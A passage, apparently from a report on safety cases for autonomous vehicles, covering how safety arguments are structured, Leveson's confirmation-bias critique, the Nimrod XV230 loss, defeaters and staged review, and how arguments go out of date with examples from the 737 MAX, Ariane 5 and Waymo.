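|---|---|---|
| Data | Gives the facts | The software recognised heavy snow in 398 of 400 runs |
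| Claim | States the conclusion | The software determines snowfall correctly |
| Warrant | Links the data to the claim | Artificial snow affects the sensor as natural snow does |
| Backing | Supports the warrant | Nothing yet |
| Rebuttal | Names exceptions | The sensor is caked with snow |
| Qualifier | States how strong the conclusion is | The software misses up to about 1.6 per cent of heavy snow, at 95 per cent confidence |

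A reviewer can accept the data here but reject the warrant, and she can tell the company that it still needs to compare artificial and natural snow. She could much more easily overlook that gap in a paragraph that only reported "398 of 400".

Hawkins, who also worked on the York guidance for autonomous systems, would divide the argument further. The risk argument contains only claims about how the system prevents each hazard. Reasons for trusting those claims, such as the competence of the testers, go into separate confidence arguments. Claims about how people run the system go into operational arguments. A marker called an operational claim point links these to the risk argument. The depot manager, for example, could read the part about cleaning the truck's visibility sensor without reading the rest. Hawkins finds that when engineers mix these claims together, the argument tends to be long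 and rambling, and readers lose sight of the risk.

A clear argument can still rest on poor evidence. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that GSN organises an argument but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. They add that some teams use GSN only to document decisions they have already made.

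### How much has anyone tested?

Safety cases spread mainly because of accidents. Hawkins traces the idea to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, after which people recommended explicit safety arguments to prevent similar accidents. This was a sensible response, but nobody had first compared companies that wrote safety cases with similar companies that did not.

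Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reviewed the research in *Safety Cases* in 2020 and called the evidence for the value of safety cases "poor". All three work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so this conclusion goes against their own interest. They found many papers on how to draw, formalise and automate safety cases, but very little on whether safety cases make systems safer or are a better use of money than other safety work.

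A 2017 NASA-funded review by Rinehart and colleagues examined the effectiveness of safety cases through a literature review and interviews with practitioners. Many practitioners were positive about safety cases, but the literature contained very little systematic testing of them. Interviews are limited evidence of whether the method works, because engineers have already spent months using it and seldom find out how the same project would have gone without it.

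Rinehart and colleagues extracted seven claims that supporters make, including that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, organise information better, clarify who is responsible and make certification more efficient. Habli and colleagues consider the claims too coarse to test. One, that safety cases "are successful where suitable", is close to true by definition, because a supporter can always say that a failed safety case was used where it was unsuitable.

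Other evidence is weaker. Some authors describe large projects that used safety cases and went well, but Habli and colleagues regard these accounts as little more than detailed anecdotes. In 2016, a study for the Health Foundation, a British charity, also pointed out the lack of empirical evaluation. The classroom trial of the hazard argument pattern had no comparison group, so it doesn't fill this gap.

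Habli and colleagues give several reasons for the shortage of evidence on whether safety cases work. Companies rarely publish their safety cases or share data about them, few funders pay for studies of them, and the work is slow. The researchers add that most safety activities lack this kind of evidence because their effects are very hard to measure. A regulator who dropped safety cases for lack of proof would probably have to replace them with something equally unproven.

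### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the creator of STPA, published the best-known critique of safety cases in 2011. As Habli and colleagues describe it, she suggested that safety cases may do harm, even leaving aside their cost. The main worry is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and overlook evidence against it. Someone writing a safety case starts from the conclusion that the system is safe and then has to support it.

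The truck example shows how this can happen to honest engineers. Suppose an engineer has to support G1.1.2 with service records. She searches for trips on which the software recorded heavy snow, finds 50, and confirms with weather data that it was snowing on all of them. The result looks perfect, but her search left out every trip on which the software missed the snow, because the software recorded no snow on those trips. To find the misses, she would have to start from the weather data, list the trucks that were on the road in heavy snow, and check which ones drove on.

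The notation does little to encourage her to do this, because core GSN has an arrow for support but none for objections. The third version of the standard, which SCSC published in 2021, added a way to draw challenges to an argument, but using it is optional.

Hawkins also associates Leveson with the criticisms that teams write the argument too late and treat it as a document to hand over. He thinks both practices make confirmation bias more likely.

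Habli and colleagues fairly reject the idea that teams write safety cases only at the end of development, since Kelly's method starts at the requirements stage. They accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible objection. Leveson promotes a different method that competes for limited safety budgets, but this interest matters little here because an independent inquiry had described nearly the same problems two years before she did.

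### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* contains its executive summary.

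Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, collected in a bay in the lower fuselage, and ignited on a hot-air duct. The crew could not reach the fire, and the bay had no automatic fire suppression. Three design decisions had created the danger. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, added to the hot-air system in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

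The aircraft's own safety case, prepared from 2001 to 2005, was supposed to find this kind of flaw. BAE Systems, successor to the original manufacturers, carried out the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to the passage of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

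The analysts had an entry for the fire hazard, H73, but nobody assessed it properly. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was both. Haddon-Cave found that, at the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing.

The ministry's team and QinetiQ should have caught this. The ministry's team gave the project to a relatively junior person and signed off the reports without studying them carefully. QinetiQ signed them off without reading any of them. The ministry's team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave said that both had been lulled into a "false sense of security". In November 2004, the same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, which he thought should have served as a warning.

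Army Technology reports that Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the inquest that mistakes in the hazard assessment had hidden the fault. He called it a "fundamental design flaw" to put fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot-air pipe.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* similarly describes the safety case as an exercise in documentation rather than analysis. This is confirmation bias across a whole organisation. The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because Nimrods had flown with the permanent refuelling equipment for only about 12 years when work on the safety case began in 2001. Haddon-Cave's (2013) *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity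 & Safety* adds that the RAF had been flying them more intensively since the late 1990s.

The Nimrod case therefore supports Leveson's objection, but the effect of the safety case is hard to separate from everything else that went wrong. The ministry was reorganising and trying to cut output costs by 20 per cent in five years, and BAE Systems rushed the safety case. An STPA by the same people under the same pressure might have been just as poor. However, the safety case added a signed document that made it appear that somebody had checked.

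### Making engineers look for flaws

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases" and bringing the work in-house. He wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. A new name might remind authors to think about danger, but it wouldn't have made anyone open the entry for H73. *MASSC*, the manual of Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA), still uses the term "safety case", but it devotes a chapter to common pitfalls, including those of the Nimrod safety case.

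Hawkins instead proposes changing the process so that a team writes one level of the risk argument, looks for reasons it might be wrong, and decides how to deal with each one. The team carries out those decisions before writing the next level. Independent review and later updates follow.

His example is a pump that gives patients insulin. The top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and it is supported by three claims about low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. A team that pauses here might ask what "routine use" leaves out. It is defined as use according to the user's guide, so a patient who misreads the guide could come to harm and the claim would still be true. Noticing this takes little work before anyone has written the lower levels. In the truck argument, a team that paused after the first level could have noticed that G1.4 was missing.

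The pump example shows how the steps fit together, but not that teams who follow them find more flaws. Showing that would require a comparison with teams who don't follow them.

### Recording doubts as defeaters

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes doubts part of the argument. It builds on Claims-Argument-Evidence, an alternative to GSN, and adds defeaters, which the team has to answer or explicitly accept as residual risk. Chen and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, explain how it also restricts the steps an author may take. There are five kinds:

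- Concretion replaces an abstract claim with a specific one. For example, "determines snowfall correctly" becomes "recognises visibility below 400 metres".
- Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one.
- Decomposition splits a claim into simpler ones.
- Calculation supports a claim with numbers.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to a test or analysis.

Each step can have a side claim that justifies it. In the truck's concretion step, the side claim would be that visibility is a good enough measure of heavy snow. A reviewer could challenge that claim directly, since a thin layer of snow can make the road slippery even when the air is clear.

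The framework aims for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. This is a demanding standard for a truck that has hardly been driven in natural snow, and it discourages a team from stopping as soon as it has enough supporting evidence. The team itself may have to decide what counts as credible.

H73 is a useful test of how far defeaters can help. Its log entry worked much like a defeater, since it recorded a specific reason why the aircraft might not be safe. The ministry's team then classed the hazard as tolerable, which is close to accepting a defeater as residual risk. Writing down the doubt was not enough, because the people who resolved it already believed the aircraft was safe. A defeater would have helped only if the team had to give a reason for accepting it and someone else had to check that reason.

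A team can also write down weak doubts that it already knows how to answer. The list would look thorough and make the argument more persuasive without making it more reliable. Chen and colleagues count the practical handling of defeaters and confirmation bias among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0. As a remedy, they propose a template that takes the team through development phases and six categories of causes: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This makes it harder to forget a whole category, but the team can still answer leniently in each one.

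### Reviewing an argument in stages

SCSC's standard sets out a review process that begins with the easiest checks. The reviewer first identifies the claims, evidence and assumptions. She then looks for structural errors, such as a circular argument or a claim with no support, which software can partly automate. Next, she checks whether the authors have explained each step well enough to follow. After that, she challenges the argument itself, and finally she audits the evidence. If the argument fails an early check, SCSC sees little point in continuing until the authors have fixed it.

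The attack on the argument uses six criteria, and each one leads to a question about the truck.

| Criterion | Question about the truck |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Did the 400 test runs include wet snow, darkness and spray from other vehicles? |
| Dependency | Do the camera and the visibility sensor fail together when snow cakes the front of the truck? |
| Definition | Does the ODD exclude so much that the claim no longer covers an ordinary winter trip? |
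| Directness | Is the evidence a test of the truck, or only a record that the engineers followed a process? |
| Relevance | Did the tests use the software version that the company wants to release? |
| Robustness | Would one more miss in 400 runs break the company's own limit? |

These questions are specific enough for a company to answer, and SCSC advises reviewers to name the particular weakness in an argument rather than call it insufficient.

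SCSC also distinguishes two ways to challenge a claim. A rebuttal is evidence for the opposite conclusion, such as a dashcam recording of the truck driving through a snowstorm. Undercutting accepts the evidence but disputes that it supports the claim. In SCSC's example, a vehicle travelling at 80 mph seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone points out that it is on a private road. For the truck, somebody might show that the snow machine produces drier flakes than the motorway gets, so the 398 successes would be weak evidence about winter service.

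The evidence audit would have been a good defence against the Nimrod failure. In SCSC's example, a reviewer opens the hazard log to check the claim that every hazard in it is closed. In the Nimrod log, 40 per cent of the hazards were still open, so a reviewer who looked at ten random entries would have had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one open hazard. This check takes an hour and needs no knowledge of aircraft.

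However, the audit would have become less useful once the ministry's team had classed H73 as tolerable. The entry would have looked settled, and the reviewer would have needed to know the aircraft well enough to ask why fuel next to a hot duct was tolerable. SCSC acknowledges this limit and calls the search for counter-evidence one of the hardest parts of the work, because it is open-ended and depends on extensive knowledge of the field.

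### Who should do the reviewing?

QinetiQ was independent, but its sign-off added only reassurance. An adviser who does not read the reports is worse than no adviser, because other people become less careful. A contract to review the truck's safety case could therefore require the reviewers to list the evidence they opened, or state that they opened none, along with the challenges they raised and how the company answered.

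Reviewers who know the system well may also be less independent. SCSC observes that the people hardest to convince are often those who know the system best, and it recommends self-review by colleagues who have kept some distance from the safety case or can put themselves in the approving authority's position. But an employee may hesitate to block a launch, so the company also needs outside reviewers whose jobs don't depend on the truck.

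Haddon-Cave thinks the culture around the review matters at least as much as the procedure. He found that the ministry's culture rewarded conformity rather than awkward questions, and he recommended one in which people ask "What if?" and "Can you prove it?" at every stage. The advice is good, but a company can easily claim to have such a culture, so a regulator could ask for examples of objections that changed a design or delayed a launch.

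The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors has an appendix on common problems with safety cases and another on the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod safety case. A list of known traps should help an inspector recognise an old mistake, such as treating a good flying record as proof of safety. It is less likely to help with a new one, and a developer can use the same list to polish its argument.

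### Are bad safety cases the problem?

Supporters of safety cases argue that Nimrod's was a bad one and that a good one would have saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave agrees, concluding that proper skill, care and attention would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. He may well be right, since the hazard was already in the log and an engineer only had to look at the compartment. But he made this judgement knowing how the aircraft had caught fire, while the team in 2004 had a long list of open hazards and did not know which one would cause an accident.

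The answer also has a logical weakness, because if people call a safety case bad only after an accident, no accident can count against the method. To test the method fairly, somebody has to judge the quality of several safety cases before the outcomes are known, then check whether the good ones did better. Hawkins, who supports the method, wrote in 2025 that practice remains mixed, with many more examples of ineffective use than good ones. If most companies write poor safety cases despite decades of guidance, a regulator has to plan for poor ones.

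A structured argument should be compared with other uses of the same effort, such as the detailed rules for each industry that Habli and colleagues mention. A rule against routing fuel lines next to exposed hot-air ducts would have dealt with the Nimrod's flaw, and an inspector with a torch could have checked that it was followed. This is a strong reason to use rules wherever engineers already know the danger.

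Rules are less helpful for a driverless truck in snow, because nobody yet knows the right minimum standard for detecting snow, and California declined to set one. Kelly also points out that when a prescriptive requirement is missing its rationale, people can't tell from the rule when the original reason no longer applies. It is sensible to use rules for known dangers and require an argument for the rest that also explains any departure from a rule.

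The objection applies partly to safety cases in general. When a company can't sell its product until a document concludes that it is safe, even a good author will tend to gather evidence for that conclusion. The remedies reduce this tendency when they give someone other than the author the time, knowledge and authority to disagree. Where nobody has these, a short list of unresolved hazards may be safer than a polished argument, because readers are less likely to mistake the list for approval.

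### Experiments that could settle more of it

A comprehension test would measure whether people understand an argument faster or more accurately as a GSN diagram than as text. This would help authors choose a format, but a reader can understand an argument fully and still not notice that goal G1.4 is missing. A better experiment would plant known flaws in a safety case, give some reviewers a diagram and others prose or only the test reports, and count how many flaws each group finds.

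An experiment comparing how well reviewers find flaws in prose and in diagrams needs many participants. If 40 per cent of reviewers find a planted flaw in prose and 60 per cent find it in a diagram, researchers would need nearly 100 reviewers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Students are easier to recruit than professionals, but they lack the field knowledge that SCSC says is needed for the hardest part of a review.

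The researchers should also include sound safety cases, because an argument might make reviewers more confident about everything. Suppose one group judges ten sound and ten flawed applications from test reports alone, and approves seven of the sound ones and five of the flawed. A second group also gets a structured argument for each application, and approves nine sound ones and eight flawed. The second group feels surer and approves 17 applications instead of 12, but it makes 11 correct decisions instead of 12. The researchers would probably miss this if they only asked the reviewers whether the argument had helped.

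Habli and colleagues want researchers to study how safety cases produce their effects and to compare rival explanations. The benefit may come from writing the case, which forces engineers to understand their own system, or from reading it, which lets reviewers find mistakes more easily. The difference matters for software that generates the argument automatically, like the SysML script for the collision avoidance system. Such a script removes much of the benefit if engineers learn by writing, but saves time with little loss if the benefit comes from reading.

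Researchers can't easily run the decisive trial, in which a company develops the same truck twice, once with a safety case and once without. Habli and colleagues say senior managers are unlikely to approve the duplicate expense. They also warn that results from one kind of system may not carry over to another.

Accident and incident records offer a cheaper approach. After each serious event, an investigator could look up the matching claim in the developer's safety case as it stood the day before. If the hazard was missing, the analysis had failed to find it. If the claim was still open, managers had launched despite a known gap. If the developer had marked the claim as supported but it was false, the argument had misled whoever relied on it. Hazard H73 belongs in the last group because the ministry had classed it as tolerable before XV230 took off.

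## Why do safety arguments go out of date?

The Nimrod's safety case was already wrong when it was signed, but an argument can also be sound at release and wrong a year later. A safety argument describes one version of a system in particular conditions, and it relies on what the developers knew and what people accepted as safe at the time. All of these can change, and each change tends to weaken a different part of the argument first.

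| What changes | What usually fails first | Example from the truck |
|---|---|---|
| The system | Evidence from an earlier version | Engineers move the visibility sensor from the roof to the bumper, so the 400 test runs no longer describe the truck |
| The operating area or surroundings | Context and assumptions | The road authority opens the hard shoulder to traffic, so the truck has nowhere to stop |
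| Knowledge from the field | An assumption, or the claim itself | Service records show that snow cakes the sensor ten times as often as the fault tree estimated |
| Standards or expectations | The meaning of "safe enough" | Regulators require a test that the truck has never taken |

If the road authority opens the hard shoulder to traffic, the truck's safety argument fails even though every test report in its file is still correct. Engineers who check only those reports will not find the problem.

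### When the system changes

When a system changes, the evidence in its safety argument is usually the first part to go out of date, because a test report describes only the version that the team tested. Machine learning makes it harder to limit how much evidence is lost, because retraining can alter the software's behaviour in situations that nobody meant to change. For example, a retrained network might recognise vehicles better but snow worse. In *The DevSafeOps Dilemma*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) review research on combining rapid software releases with safety work and conclude that a developer has to analyse the whole system at each release, including the hardware, even if only the software has changed, because safety depends on how the parts interact.

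A change can also undermine the hazard assessment, which is harder to notice than an outdated test. The Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known example, though it involves automation on a crewed airliner rather than autonomy. The function at fault, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger, further-forward engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

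In its original design, MCAS acted only at high speed, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and removed the g-force condition, so a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor was enough to trigger it.

Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said in its September 2019 recommendations that Boeing had based this rating on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem, counter it without exceptional skill, and follow a memorised procedure. Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but it had not simulated the sensor failure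 that could cause the movement. In service, a faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about disagreeing speed and altitude readings, so the crew had to make sense of several problems at once.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, MCAS acted on false readings from one sensor and pushed the nose down repeatedly.

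Several groups that needed to know about the change knew only part of it or nothing at all. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that examined the certification in 2019, found that the certification documents had not kept up with the changes to MCAS and that nobody had adequately reviewed or validated the design assumptions. Information had reached the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The FAA staff who decide what training pilots need did not know that MCAS now worked at low speed. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those staff about MCAS. Only one of the two stood trial, and a jury acquitted him. The pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, so most airline pilots first heard of it after the Lion Air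 crash.

Safety arguments for driverless vehicles also rely on assumptions about people, even though the truck has no pilot whose reactions its developer could overestimate. Stolte's team lowered one rating because a cap on the truck's steering gave other motorists longer to react. Suppose a later release raised the cap so that the truck could steer around debris. The new steering might pass all its tests, but the lower rating would no longer be justified. To notice this, an engineer would have to know that an assumption about other drivers depended on a number in the steering software.

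MCAS also shows that people can miss a change when the name stays the same. Boeing's staff and the FAA could discuss "MCAS" while each had a different function in mind. Release notes for the truck that mention only "improved steering" would create the same risk, so the engineers should state the old limit and the new one.

### When the surroundings change

Unchanged software can become dangerous when it moves to a new setting. In June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its engines started. Its guidance equipment included software that had worked on the older Ariane 4. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed faster, so a number in the software became too large for the memory reserved for it. The main unit and the backup ran the same software, and both shut down. The Ariane 4 flight record was evidence that the software worked, but only at the speeds Ariane 4 reached.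 *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (de la Vara, Borg and colleagues, 2016) attributes the accident to poor management of changes in assumptions and operating conditions.

A company that extends its truck's route at least knows that it is doing so, and in California it must apply to the state first. But according to *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis*, a new operating context also requires engineers to examine the documents they produced throughout the safety work, which takes time and resources. Nouri and colleagues report that Torc's public self-assessment describes how the company expands the ODD in steps but not how each step affects the safety requirements. Torc may well analyze these effects internally, but outsiders can't tell.

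Surroundings also change without any decision by the developer. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) gives new traffic signs and traffic rules as reasons why automated vehicles need updates after release. The truck company does not have to approve a new road sign, so its procedures would not start a review when one appears. The company needs somebody to watch for such changes, for example by reading the road authority's plans for the hard shoulder.

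Some changes last only a few hours. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Asking remote staff about a traffic light that has lost power can work well at one junction but fail when a whole district loses power. If, to use invented figures, 800 cars each sent one request within ten minutes and each answer took 30 seconds, the staff would have 400 minutes of work, enough to fully occupy 40 people for those ten minutes. If a developer had measured response times only on ordinary days, its evidence would be accurate but would depend on an unstated assumption that cars ask for help independently of one another.

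### When experience contradicts the argument

Field experience can reveal that a claim was false from the start. NHTSA's letter of 8 July 2026 about driverless vehicles and first responders provides some evidence of this kind. According to Mondaq's summary, vehicles drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency named no company and set no performance standard. It told developers to bring solutions to meetings it planned to schedule by the end of the month.

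NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", the subject of ISO 21448, rather than a malfunction, so a developer cannot answer the letter by proving that its sensors and computers rarely break down. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, also denied that the incidents were rare "edge cases", according to RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026). Developers can sometimes accept a rare situation as residual risk, but a recurring one is a known hazard that needs a safety measure.

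A developer that claimed before launch that its vehicles respond safely to emergency scenes now has a specific reason to doubt that claim. It has to check its own records, because the letter covers the whole industry and, as Mondaq and RTTNews report it, gives no incident rate to compare with the developer's own estimate. A developer that made no such claim has found a gap in its safety argument. The letter also shows why a company's own records may not be enough. If five companies each have three such incidents, each may treat them as unrelated, while the regulator sees fifteen cases of the same problem.

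Waymo's attempt to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses failed or was incomplete. US drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arms, but Waymo's cars repeatedly did not. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo says it had updated its software by 17 November, and in December it filed a voluntary recall of about 3,000 vehicles. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine. The Austin district's spokesperson said violations had continued after the recall.

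NHTSA later opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a remedy worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It noted that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but a citation count leaves out violations that nobody recorded or cited.

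How much these events weaken a claim made before deployment depends on how the claim is worded. One confirmed violation refutes "the vehicle always stops for a school bus with flashing lights" but not "the vehicle passes stopped school buses less often than human drivers do". Waymo makes a comparative claim, that its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses. To test it, an outsider would need the number of violations, the number of stopped school buses the cars encountered, and the rate at which human drivers commit the same violation on the same streets.

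After a repair, the developer must also support a new claim, that the update removed the defect. Suppose, for illustration, that the cars illegally passed a school bus once in every 1,000 encounters before the update. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 consecutive encounters without a violation. Waymo's chief safety officer says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters a week, so a fleet with that many encounters could collect this evidence within a school term. A company that wanted the evidence before declaring the remedy complete would have to rely on simulation and closed-course tests, or keep its cars away from school buses in the meantime.

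A software update may also fail to address the cause of an incident. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's preliminary findings in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The car's first response was correct, but in STPA terms the agent's wrong answer put a false entry into its process model. Tests of how well the software recognised buses would have missed this cause, so the safety argument would also need a claim, backed by evidence, that remote staff answer accurately.

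People sometimes disagree about which claim an event contradicts. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle. She had minor injuries. Blad reports Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that by the company's model an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. This supports a claim about how the car reacts to sudden danger. NHTSA is also investigating how the car is meant to behave around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo's comparison cannot settle that question as well, because a car might react faster than any human and still have been going too fast for a street full of children.

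### When standards or expectations change

A sound safety argument can also go out of date because other people change what they require, even if the evidence is still true and the system behaves as before. The conformity case, which follows a standard clause by clause, is usually the first to go out of date. Nouri and colleagues describe new automotive standards for artificial intelligence and for automated driving systems, which add requirements to those in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

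The emergency-scene letter quickly led Representative Kevin Mullin to introduce a bill that would turn its demands into law. According to Mondaq, operators would have to run a 24-hour hotline for emergency services and answer within 30 seconds. Authorities could order vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours, and operators would have two minutes to comply. NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated vehicles for the first time since 2017 and working towards a national performance standard.

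If the two-minute rule became law and applied to trucks, the truck might have to stop on the hard shoulder to comply, because at 80 km/h it covers about 2.7 kilometres in two minutes and may not pass an exit in that distance. The unsupported claim that it stops in a safe place (G1.4) would then matter more. The truck's engineers would also need a new claim that the operations centre can pass on an order in time. Their existing evidence would still be correct, but it would not cover the new requirement.

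Comparisons with human drivers can go out of date even if no rule changes. Suppose that trucks with human drivers have one serious crash per 40 million kilometres on this motorway, and the driverless truck has one per 50 million. The company could truthfully call its truck safer. If haulage companies then buy trucks with better automatic braking and the rate for human drivers falls to one per 80 million, the claim becomes false. Nouri and colleagues ask how many fewer crashes such a comparison means, and compared with which driver. The answer should also include a date, so that somebody knows when to update the figure.

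### How engineers handle change

Change impact analysis is the work of finding out which claims and evidence a change affects. The largest survey of how engineers do this for safety evidence dates from November 2013 to January 2014, when De la Vara and colleagues collected 97 valid responses, mostly by advertising in LinkedIn groups and mailing lists. Aerospace was the most common field, and because the respondents volunteered, they may have cared more about the subject than their colleagues did. The survey is still useful because it covered 16 industries and respondents reported how often each problem arose.

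About half of the respondents said they had analysed the impact of changes during development in most or every project, but only 23 per cent had done so for changes during maintenance, when the system is already in use. The lower figure may partly reflect respondents who worked only on new products, but changes during maintenance matter for a driverless fleet, which spends most of its life in service and receives software updates throughout.

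The survey also suggests that safety cases may lag behind the systems they describe. Respondents reported that changes to requirements, source code and safety analyses prompted an impact analysis in most projects, but 29 per cent said that changes had affected the safety case in few projects or none. De la Vara and colleagues suggest two harmless explanations. Engineers may make the changes before the safety case refers to the altered documents, or the changes may not matter to it. The worrying explanation is that companies change the evidence without updating the argument. The survey cannot show which explanation is most common.

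Tracing the effects of a change was mostly manual work, such as reading documents and asking colleagues. Sixty-eight per cent of respondents did it by hand when assumptions or operating conditions changed, 56 per cent when safety cases changed and 32 per cent when source code changed. Engineers therefore had the least help with assumptions, which were central to both the Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX accidents.

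| Difficulty | Respondents who met it in most or every project |
|---|---|
| Insufficient tool support | 50% |
| Estimating the effort that a change will need | 47% |
| The vast number of documents and other items to trace | 41% |
| Missing links between them | 37% |
| Determining how a change affects safety | 33% |
| The time needed to evaluate the consequences | 32% |

#### Effort

Later research suggests that the effort is still a serious obstacle. Nouri and colleagues cite an estimate by Munk and Schweizer that updating a safety case may take up to two weeks after a bug fix, and longer after adding a feature or expanding the ODD. The same review reports that the driverless-car company AutoX said its testing tools let it update software within two days, and that the truck developer Kodiak tests a new build against its stable version every week. These figures come from different companies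 and measure different things, but they show how software could change faster than its safety case. If a company released an update every week and needed two weeks to revise the argument, its vehicles would always be running software that the argument did not yet cover. The company could release less often, analyse less thoroughly, or find a faster way to update the argument.

Nouri and colleagues, whose affiliations include Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars, reviewed published papers and companies' safety reports but did not measure how often each problem occurs. Some of their evidence comes from position papers and companies' own accounts. The companies write mostly about testing and little about safety analysis, so their public reports contain almost nothing about how they update that analysis.

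#### Missing links and lost knowledge

A link between two documents may not be enough to keep a safety argument up to date. One respondent to the 2013–14 survey complained that links came without explanations, so nobody could tell whether a change undermined the reasoning. For example, a file may link the truck's 60-second limit for starting the minimal risk manoeuvre to a successful track test without recording that engineers chose the limit for a speed of 80 km/h. If a later team raises the speed to 90 km/h, the stopping distance on snow grows from about 125 to about 155 metres, and the truck covers 1.5 kilometres in the 60 seconds instead of 1.3. The test would still show that the manoeuvre starts on time, but nobody would know to reconsider the limit.

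Some knowledge exists only in people's heads and is lost when they leave. Respondents mentioned undocumented source code, ageing systems, and a shortage of staff with the right skills. Some also thought that the people assessing a change knew too little to judge its consequences. Long experience did not seem to help much, since how often respondents met the difficulties correlated only weakly with how many years or projects they had spent on such analyses. But experienced people may take on harder projects, which would hide some of the benefit of experience.

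Machine learning adds another kind of missing link. Nouri and colleagues cite research showing that it is hard to trace a problem's source through a learned model, and that engineers need to link requirements to models and training data. For example, if the truck's snow software fails after retraining, the team needs to know which training images it added or removed, as well as which version of the code it shipped.

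#### Suppliers

A safety argument often depends on parts that the developer does not control. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a component before it knows which vehicle will use it, by assuming what the manufacturer will need. The manufacturer has to check those assumptions later, and a mismatch may force one side to change its design. For example, the maker of the truck's snow sensor might assume that the vehicle has a heated cover to keep ice off. If the truck's designers remove the heater to save power, the sensor still meets its specification, but the evidence for G1.1.2 no longer applies.

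The supplier can also change the sensor. A new version of the sensor's internal software might smooth readings over a longer period, which would delay the response to a squall. The supplier could reasonably consider this an improvement, because it does not know about the truck's 60-second limit. The contract should therefore require the supplier to report any change in the sensor's behavior, even if the sensor still meets the specification.

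Impact analysis involves people with different interests, and one respondent listed suppliers, customers, engineers and lawyers among them. This makes it partly a social problem, which better software won't solve. Of the 76 respondents who suggested improvements, 67 per cent wanted better information, such as clearer links, guidance or training, and 36 per cent wanted better tools. Only two mentioned communication between the people involved, although poor communication was a large part of what went wrong with the 737 MAX.

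## How can the argument be kept current?

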